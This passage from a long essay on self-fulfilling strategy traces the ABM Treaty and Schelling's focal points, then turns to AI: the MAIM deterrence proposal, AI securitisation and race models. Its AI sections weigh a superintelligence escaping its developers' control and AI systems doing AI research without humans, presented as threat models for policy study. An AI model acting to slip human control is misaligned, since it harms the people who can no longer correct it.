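Wheeler objected that nobody could predict how Moscow would react. McNamara called it "inconceivable" that Moscow would not react, citing an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate. He also cited the United States' own reaction. The year before, he had asked Congress for missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, partly in case the Soviet Union built a full-scale defence. "We have over-reacted," he told the chiefs. General John McConnell of the Air Force concluded instead that the Soviet defences had at least cost the Americans a lot of money.

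In 1970 Schelling told The Harvard Crimson that the United States might have built a missile defence years earlier "except that something got into Secretary McNamara". He explained that associates of Harvard's Center for International Affairs had made contact with several key people on McNamara's staff. This is plausible, because McNamara's argument in Texas closely resembled the one from Cambridge, and Rowen had worked for him. But Schelling was describing his own circle's success, and McNamara could have learned from his own budget how defences provoke more missiles. Without the theory, McNamara would probably still have resisted because of cost and reliability, as Eisenhower had, but those objections alone would have been harder to sustain once the technology improved.

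He expected a difficult fight in Congress, where he thought about 40 per cent of members would back a missile defence and only 25 per cent would oppose it. Johnson asked twice for a middle course. McNamara suggested a small system, which could protect missile silos or stop a light attack, while the government tried to negotiate a freeze with Moscow.

In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara explain the danger of missile defences. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and offence was immoral. That September, in the speech that described the "action-reaction phenomenon", McNamara announced that the United States would build a light defence against Chinese missiles, although he had told Johnson nine months earlier that the Chinese threat did not yet require one. The argument against missile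 defences had persuaded McNamara, but it had not persuaded the Soviet government or prevented an American deployment.

### Why Nixon signed

In *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 2009), first published in 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler gives the Cambridge strategists much of the credit for what happened next. He calls them an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and whom governments consult on technical questions. Leaders had no experience of nuclear war to guide them, so experts' theories and models shaped what they expected of it. In Adler's view, the American experts played a key part in creating an understanding of arms control that both governments came to share. Some of his readers hope to do something similar. An Effective Altruism Forum post on the article compares Adler's experts with the effective altruism community,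 many of whose members work on the risks of AI.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) gives a less flattering account of the American side. President Nixon came to office wanting a missile defence. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, thought that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites across the country. The secretary of state, William Rogers, and the chief arms control negotiator, Gerard Smith, opposed it for much the same reasons the Cambridge strategists had given.

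Congress broke the deadlock. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their twelve sites soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress allowed the United States. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites for each side.

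Laird and Packard changed their minds as soon as Congress seemed willing to pay for more. The Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, and the negotiators later lowered the ratio to two to one. The Pentagon then proposed to put short-range interceptors beside every missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

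Kissinger had contributed to the 1960 journal issue, but he was not simply applying its ideas. In May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". He and other officials could accept the same treaty without sharing a strategic theory. Laird and Packard supported limits because of what Congress would pay for, and Smith and Rogers because they thought missile defence dangerous.

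This weakens Adler's thesis, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the theory also influenced Congress. Wiesner and other scientists testified against Safeguard, giving senators who disliked its cost a respectable strategic reason to vote against it. The theory may have persuaded some senators and helped others justify a position they already held. Many voters simply didn't want the weapons nearby, and local people protested when the Army tried to place nuclear-armed interceptors near Boston, Chicago and Seattle. Without the theory, Safeguard would still have been in trouble because of its cost, the technical doubts and the protests, but Smith and Rogers would have had a much weaker case for giving up missile defence permanently.

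### What Soviet leaders accepted

American and Soviet scientists had many chances to discuss the idea at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, and in a smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. According to *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the archives of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Brennan was one of the group's organisers. The chemist Paul Doty led it from 1963 to 1975 with money from the Ford Foundation.

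The dates are at least consistent with Adler's account. Kosygin rejected limits on missile defence in 1967, and three years later his government accepted low limits almost at once. Some Soviet scientists understood the argument. In July 1967 the physicist Andrei Sakharov urged the party leadership in a letter to accept the American offer to restrict missile defences. But he also pointed out that the United States was richer and technically stronger, and so would do better in an unrestricted race. The leadership refused to let him publish his views.

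Sakharov's second reason could have persuaded a Soviet leader who had never heard of stable deterrence. In 1967 the Soviet Union was ahead in deploying missile defences, but by 1970 the United States was building Safeguard with better radars and computers. A treaty would stop the Americans from using their technical lead. It would also recognise the Soviet Union as an equal, which Soviet negotiators insisted on throughout. Gavin adds that relations had begun to improve before the two countries reached any arms control agreement, so the treaty may have been as much a result of the improvement as a cause of it.

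Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives "limited and mixed", and sees reason to believe that Soviet leaders still hoped for some margin of superiority. In interviews with American researchers around the end of the Cold War, retired Soviet officers generally described nuclear war as a catastrophe that neither side could escape, but they did not usually treat their own country's vulnerability as worth preserving. Their belief was weaker than the theory's, which holds that each side should want the other to be able to retaliate. Soviet policy also fits the weaker belief, since the government never gave up its defence of Moscow, as it might have been expected to do if it were convinced that defending cities was dangerous.

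Adler is probably right that American experts gave both governments a common language for negotiating. There is much less evidence that the experts changed what Soviet leaders wanted.

### A premise written into law

The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) contains the strategists' argument in a single sentence. The two governments declared that limits on missile defence would do much towards "curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" and make nuclear war less likely. The main articles are short:

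- Article I bans any defence of the national territory, and any base for such a defence.
- Article III allows each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each may have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors.
- Article V bans defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also bans launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly.
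- Article XI commits both sides to go on negotiating limits on offensive weapons.
- Article XV makes the treaty permanent, but lets either side withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). A protocol signed in July 1974 limited each side to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States chose to defend its silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota (Federation of American Scientists, *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*).

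The ABM Treaty is an unusually strong case of performativity. Mäki objects that using a theory only causes changes and does not constitute them, but this does not apply to the treaty, because the two governments created the ban by signing and ratifying the document. American regulators had made one of Black and Scholes's assumptions more accurate by relaxing the rules on borrowing. The treaty went further by making it a permanent legal duty for each side to leave its cities open to retaliation, as deterrence theory assumed they were. Politicians still made the treaty, however, and some of them had reasons other than the theory.

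The treaty changed the law much more than it changed actual missile defences. American cities had no missile defence in 1972, and Congress was unwilling to pay for one. The limit of 100 launchers also left room for the 96 that McNamara's memorandum had expected around Moscow. The United States closed its Grand Forks site early in 1976, although the treaty allowed it to keep the site. The protocol came into force that May, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1977). By then the United States had no working missile defence. The ban probably mattered more in the 1980s, when President Reagan's officials wanted to develop defences in space and had to argue about what the treaty allowed.

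The treaty also included a limit that the theory alone would not have produced. According to the theory, defending silos should make a first strike less attractive, but the treaty let each side defend only one silo field, with 100 interceptors. The limit had a practical purpose, since a large network of radars and interceptors around the silos could have become the beginning of a national defence.

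### Multiple warheads and the end of the treaty

The preamble's prediction about offensive weapons did not come true. An agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers on each side, but not the number of warheads on each missile. McNamara had ordered multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and the treaty now banned large-scale defences. The United States kept deploying multiple warheads anyway, and by 1975 it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. The Soviet Union soon deployed multiple warheads of its own.

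The history supports one half of the theory better than the other. The possibility of Soviet defences helped drive an American build-up, as McNamara admitted to the chiefs. Removing that possibility did not reverse the build-up, because by then the new warheads had other uses, including hitting more of the targets in the war plan.

Multiple warheads also made deterrence less stable in the way the theorists had feared. In the missile example, each attacking missile destroys half a missile on average, and the two sides settle at a fixed number. If each missile carries three warheads, each as effective as the original, it destroys one and a half missiles on average, and the two sides can never both have enough. The historian James Cameron reports that the 1972 agreements had fitted Schelling's idea of arms control well. By 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

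The withdrawal clause had been a concession to officials who hoped to build defences one day. Smith's side and the Soviet delegation thought it unnecessary, but the Pentagon and Kissinger's staff insisted on it. President George W. Bush used it almost thirty years later, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* notes that construction then began in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty would have banned.

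In May 2002, when the American withdrawal was already under way, the two countries agreed to cut their forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each, although the theory predicted an offensive build-up. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes this as the largest numerical reduction in any nuclear arms treaty. It is a weak test of the theory, because the planned American system was far too small to stop a Russian attack. In 2018, however, President Putin announced several new weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. That looks like the reaction McNamara had predicted, though a leader who wanted the weapons anyway would have given the same explanation.

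## Strategy written to fulfil itself, from focal points to AI deterrence

The ABM Treaty took years to negotiate, but Schelling thought rivals could sometimes settle on a limit without negotiating if the limit was a focal point. A focal point is the solution people expect one another to pick when several would work. His account suggests how a published strategy could bring about the behaviour it describes.

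One of his examples is a couple who lose each other in a department store. They can meet anywhere, as long as both go to the same place. Neither can choose a place simply by predicting where the other will go, because the other is trying to make the same prediction. They need a place obvious enough that each expects the other to think of it.

In the 1950s Schelling tried similar problems on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. The players had to match one another's answers without communicating:

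| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Tick one of 16 squares in a grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top left |
| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 made equal piles |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name any sum of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Choose a place to meet in New York | A majority chose Grand Central Station |
| Choose a time for that meeting | Nearly all chose noon |

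Two people from Schelling's sample would match on the top left square alone about one time in three, compared with one time in 16 on any square for two people ticking at random.

The obvious answer depended on who was playing. Schelling was teaching at Yale, a train ride from Grand Central, and he told the Richmond Fed (2005) that many of his players were students. On a trip across the country, he and two companions had all thought of the main post office as the obvious place to meet, because they had been collecting their mail at post offices along the way.

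People coordinated even when one of them had to accept a smaller prize. In one game, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both chose heads, the prizes were reversed if both chose tails, and neither got anything if their choices differed. Sixteen of the 22 As and 15 of the 22 Bs chose heads. Most Bs accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to choose heads, in which case choosing tails would have won them nothing.

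An outsider can also create a focal point. In another game, one player has lost $16 and the other has found it. Each writes down a claim, and they lose all the money if the claims add up to more than $16. A mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and tells each that the other has heard the same suggestion. All 15 players followed the suggestion, although the mediator had no power over them.

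But a suggestion can lose its effect when it is one of several. Two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to agree on how to share a $25 tax, and most split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most players split the tax equally.

### The tradition of not using nuclear weapons

Schelling applied the idea to nuclear weapons in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. By then, some were small enough for soldiers to treat as a kind of artillery. He argued that they were still different because of a tradition of not using them, which he called a "jointly recognized expectation". He asked readers to imagine writing down a limit on nuclear weapons and winning a prize if everyone else wrote the same one. He predicted that people would match only on simple limits, because a limit on size or range could be set at any value.

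If the tradition consists of expectations, people can change it by what they say. Schelling thought that merely discussing a ban on nuclear tests at length would probably strengthen the tradition, and that using nuclear explosives to move earth might weaken it.

President Eisenhower's government tried to weaken the taboo on nuclear weapons. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel lecture (2005), recounts that the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy paper that declared nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". He never used them, and Schelling commented on such declarations that "saying so cannot make it so". By 1964, when President Johnson pointed out that no nation had used an atomic weapon against another for "19 peril-filled years", the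 record had itself become a reason not to break it.

Soviet purchases suggest that Moscow had the same expectation. In the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs. That capability would have been useless in a war that was bound to turn nuclear. Schelling (2005) also listed wars in which nuclear states did not use their nuclear weapons, including Israel's war with Egypt in 1973, Britain's war over the Falklands and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. None of those opponents had nuclear weapons, so fear of direct nuclear retaliation doesn't explain the restraint.

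Schelling did not create the tradition of not using nuclear weapons, since Dulles was complaining about it seven years before *The Strategy of Conflict* appeared. Historians can't easily separate its effect from those of other reasons for restraint, such as pressure from allies. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, for example, flew to Washington during the Korean War to plead with President Truman not to use the bomb. According to *The Nuclear Taboo* (2003), an academic article, scholars did not yet fully understand how the tradition arose.

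Schelling was, however, openly trying to strengthen the nuclear taboo. In 2005 he hoped that new nuclear states, perhaps Iran or North Korea, would at least hold back because they recognised how widely others acclaimed it. Telling readers that everyone recognises a taboo is one way to make more of them recognise it. A gloomier prediction did not fulfil itself. In 1960 *The New York Times* carried a front-page warning from the novelist C. P. Snow that nuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless governments made deep cuts in their arsenals. They did not make the cuts, and there was no nuclear war.

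The games and the nuclear tradition suggest that a text needs four things to create or strengthen a focal point:

- **Several possible outcomes.** Expectations make no difference in a game with only one stable outcome, such as a prisoner's dilemma played once.
- **A shared audience.** Each reader has to know that the others have received the same message, as the players with the mediator did.
- **A conspicuous option.** In a game where two commanders had to draw matching boundaries on a map, most players followed the river. The 15 who avoided it drew 14 different lines.
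- **A reason to expect others to follow.** As in the stag hunt, each reader must think the others likely enough to go along.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence for AI that relies on this kind of shared recognition. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which had recently won a defence contract.

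*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no major power would let a rival alone build superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not start. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

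The sabotage would escalate in steps. States would begin by spying on a rival's developers and then interfere covertly to slow or spoil the work. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on data centres or their power plants. Further steps would be attacks on many data centres at once and threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation designs the next.

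They vary in how far they present MAIM as a fact. In the abstract, it "already describes the strategic picture". In the executive summary, states are "already approaching" it, and in the introduction it "could emerge". Their argument combines claims about the present with proposals:

| Presented as already true | Proposed |
|---|---|
| Rivals can spy on and sabotage AI projects fairly easily. | States should develop more cyberattacks, so that they need not use missiles. |
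| Nobody can defend large data centres against missiles, and burying them would take years. | States should agree not to fortify them, and should build them far from cities. |
| States will disable a project that threatens their survival. | States should make the steps of escalation clear, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. |
| Governments cannot tell from spying alone which projects are dangerous. | States should accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. |

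Hendrycks and colleagues connect the two columns when they write that, to stabilise the situation without long treaty negotiations, "all that is necessary is that states collectively recognize their strategic situation". If they are right, describing the situation convincingly helps create it. If governments read the paper, came to expect sabotage and held back, their use of the paper would make it more accurate, which is Barnesian performativity.

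The claim that MAIM already exists is the weaker part. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, asks why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Sabotage might have been secret, or no project might yet have alarmed a rival enough. In either case, nobody could tell whether deterrence was working or there was nothing to deter. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to adapt as officials grasp the danger.

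### Outcomes and audience

MAIM seems to have several possible outcomes, because the danger of sabotage depends partly on how the victim sees it. Suppose a state gains 5 by sabotaging a rival's project and loses 20 if the rival answers with war. Sabotage is worth it only if the chance of war is below one in four. That chance might be 40 per cent if governments regard sabotage as plain aggression, but 10 per cent if they regard it as the normal response to a reckless project. The threat of sabotage is believable only in the second case, so a text that persuaded governments to see sabotage as normal could make MAIM work.

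Another possible stable outcome is a slower race rather than deterrence. MIRI's analyst reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the governments of the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, while both projects continued more slowly.

It is harder to judge whether Chinese officials accept MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts understand the argument and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert. An American planner can sensibly assume this, but it isn't evidence that anyone in Beijing accepts MAIM. Official alarm about a rival's AI isn't evidence either. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) mentions that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. A government with that concern could decide to protect its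 networks, build its own AI faster or seek an agreement. Adopting MAIM would mean something more specific, such as warning that a certain kind of AI project would provoke sabotage.

Chinese readers also have a reason to distrust Hendrycks and colleagues. The mediator in Schelling's game had no stake in the money, whereas they want the "broader Western world" to stay at the forefront of AI and recommend export controls on chips alongside deterrence. A Chinese official could fully accept their warning about the danger of a monopoly and still see the paper as an argument for American advantage.

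### The missing red line

For MAIM to work as deterrence, governments have to agree on what would trigger sabotage. Its conspicuous name does not help them agree, though the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* calls such acronyms undeniably effective at catching attention.

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI research has no comparable moment. As MIRI observes, AI systems take over the work gradually, so a government can move towards full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and foreign spies will know even less. People can also make a model more capable after training. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues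 that states would be less able to observe each other's progress than MAIM requires.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that "a huge fleet" of AI systems designing their successors would be a clear enough case for sabotage. This is the kind of simple, qualitative limit that Schelling thought people could converge on. But it is much harder to see than a nuclear explosion, and it comes late. David Abecassis, a critic, argues that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years.

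They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They add that courts enforce vague words like "reasonable" every day. Neither example is strong support, because rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, and vague laws work because a judge decides what they mean. If Washington and Beijing disagree about whether a project is "destabilizing", no judge will settle the dispute before one of them acts.

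Inspections could make a red line visible, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the threat to get inspections but can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't yet see. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and build up from there, which could work if that espionage is good enough.

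MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in large data centres. Governments can count buildings more easily than they can judge algorithms. But no particular number of chips stands out as a limit, and governments would have to give up some useful AI as well as the dangerous kind.

### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Suppose that success in building superintelligence is worth *V* more to a state than holding back, and that a failed attempt costs it *C*. If *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, racing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *sC*. The threat deters only if *s* is greater than *V*/(*V* + *C*). With invented values:

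| Value of success (*V*) | Cost of failure (*C*) | Chance of stopping the project must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 100 | 2 | 98% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

The more a state hopes to gain, the more reliable the sabotage has to be. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as possible control of the world, which puts their proposal near the second row. MIRI doubts that sabotage could be that reliable. A developer can restart spoiled work from an earlier version, and an attack is unlikely to reach every machine. Sabotage would therefore probably delay a project rather than end it.

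Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make a related objection. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the sabotage. If the two losses are equal, *C* is zero and racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. The remedy is to raise *C* by threatening things other than the project, as in the third row. But MIRI warns that this turns a threat to stop the project into a threat to punish the country, which carries a greater risk of war.

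In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja make a weaker claim, that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway, because early sabotage shows that worse may follow, and protecting a project uses up resources the state could have spent on research. They also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation. They say MAIM works by pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so nobody has to survive a first strike or even know who did the sabotage. The mechanism does differ, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

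The size of the prize is disputed. A Lowy Institute commentary argues that in a winner-takes-all race each side would launch an unsafe system to stop the other from launching first, even if both knew that it might destroy them. That follows if leaders consider defeat about as bad as extinction. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, examines the broader competition to build AI that can do most things people can. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, contends that such AI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, *V* is smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, which would make sabotage a more effective deterrent but a less necessary one.

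### How the strategy could backfire

Critics also fear that poor intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection applies to racing for superintelligence in general, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce the danger. They are right that the technology alone could create this risk, since governments could panic about a rival's AI without ever hearing of MAIM, but their reply omits the possible effects of publishing the strategy. A government that believes rivals will sabotage any serious AI project has a reason to hide or fortify its own. Its rivals, having read that only a state seeking dominance would do that, then have a reason to strike.

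Merton's two nations armed themselves into war in much this way, and the underlying fear need not be accurate. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. They might attack if they thought a rival would soon be able to disarm them with AI, even if the rival never could. Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the uncertain period before such AI arrives. On that view, a successful MAIM would prolong the danger, because it is meant to postpone superintelligence. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the greater danger because competitors in a hurry neglect safety, and on his view the delay would help.

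The Cold War supports MAIM less than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They cite the ABM Treaty as a case of superpowers deliberately preserving their shared vulnerability, but Nixon's officials had several other reasons to sign it, and the build-up of warheads continued. Under MAIM, data centres would take the place of the undefended cities. Unlike cities, the data centres would also be the source of the threat, so a government would be leaving exposed what it might hope to win with.

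### Leicht's warning about securitisation

A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Leicht questioned one of its assumptions in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. "Securitisation" here means moving decisions about AI from companies and civilian officials to the military and intelligence agencies. Leicht argued that this shift was not inevitable, and that people who kept calling it inevitable were helping to bring it about.

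In the spring of 2025, plenty of evidence pointed the other way. AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The Chinese government seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than military contractors. Competing companies were already paying for rapid progress, so the American government had less reason to take over AI development than it had with the atomic bomb.

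Leicht suggested that some people had motives for predicting securitisation anyway. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors could win business. Safety advocates might find that Republicans who disliked regulating a commercial product would accept controls on a strategic one. Other policy organisations then adapted their proposals to what everyone was predicting. As more money and attention went into security, the prediction would look more accurate, and fewer people would ask whether securitisation was a good idea. Leicht thought it would be hard to reverse, since secrecy keeps outside experts from challenging decisions and agencies rarely give up budgets.

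This prophecy meets the four conditions better than MAIM does. AI policy could have gone several ways. The people who write about it in Washington read one another. "National security" is an easy label to recognise, and an analyst who expects everyone else to use it has good reason to use it too. None of these writers needs to inspect a foreign data centre or trust a rival government.

Leicht explains how a prediction could spread among analysts, but he doesn't trace any government decision to one. He accepts that the security dangers may be greater than he thinks, and that AI could become capable enough to make government intervention almost unavoidable. If intelligence agencies take more control after AI systems prove useful for attacking computer networks, they may be reacting to the systems rather than to analysts' predictions. His remedy also relies on the mechanism he criticises. He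 names free-market conservatives, opponents of an arms race and safety researchers as a possible coalition against securitisation, and one reason to do so publicly is that each group is more likely to join if it expects the others to.

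## AI race models and their readers in government and industry

Leicht worried about policy analysts in Washington who repeat one another's predictions. The broader idea that companies and countries are racing to build powerful AI has reached many more people, and it comes in three forms. Formal models specify players, choices and payoffs to work out what rational players would do. Narrative scenarios tell a story about the coming years. Slogans, such as "America Must Win the AI War", declare a race without specifying the payoffs.

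As with the Cold War theories, officials or executives may have had access to one of these texts, picked up its vocabulary, used it to justify their decisions, or decided differently because of it.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

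If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all *n* teams are equally careful, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *es* more to it than a rival's win. But its AI is more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if μ/(*en*) is more than 1. With five teams, μ at 2 and *e* at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

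The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead. There are exceptions. For example, when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

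Armstrong and colleagues predicted a dangerous race, but a government that accepted their prediction would have no reason to join one. They recommended building trust between teams, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

The paper could have reached officials through Jason Matheny, who researched existential risk at its publisher, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Matheny later worked at the National Security Commission on AI and then at the White House, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These connections don't show whether he used the paper.

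### Two arguments for restraint

Later modellers asked whether states would want to race at all. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted two assumptions that advocates of a race usually make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argued that the same assumptions make racing too dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project, or steal the research and keep up. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal threat if its developers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

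They concluded that the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table works only if the second number in each pair belongs to the state choosing the row. Read the usual way, cooperation would always be better and there would be no dilemma.)

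With these payoffs, a state does better by cooperating if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to exceed one in two. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. This is true in that restraint remains an equilibrium, but a mild preference makes it much harder to reach.

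Another of their examples shows how much the decision to build can depend on a forecast about the rival. The United States believes it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, but it would have held back if it had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 per cent.

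*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In the model, each of two states either races or pauses to make its AI safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. When technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), is low, a small advantage in speed nearly decides the race.

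Let *s* be 0.85, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. For two evenly matched states, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / [2(1 − *s*)] − 1

and the better reply to a rival that races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1) / [2(1 − *s*)] − 1.

Between these two thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does:

| | Both race if *C* is below | Each copies the other if *C* is between | Both pause if *C* is above |
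|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the first row, two governments that thought catastrophe was nine times as bad as a safe victory was good would both pause, even if they didn't trust each other. An uneven race can end differently. If one state would win 90 per cent of the time when both did the same thing, and *C* is 2, then under the first row's assumptions the leader pauses and the trailing state races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

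Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see *C* as high. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. This is weak evidence about the current American government, since President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Two of the paper's contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

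### Models for policymakers

RAND has returned to the prisoner's dilemma, the game its researchers made famous in the 1950s. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) addresses policymakers and cites both *Racing to the Precipice* and *The Manhattan Trap*. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

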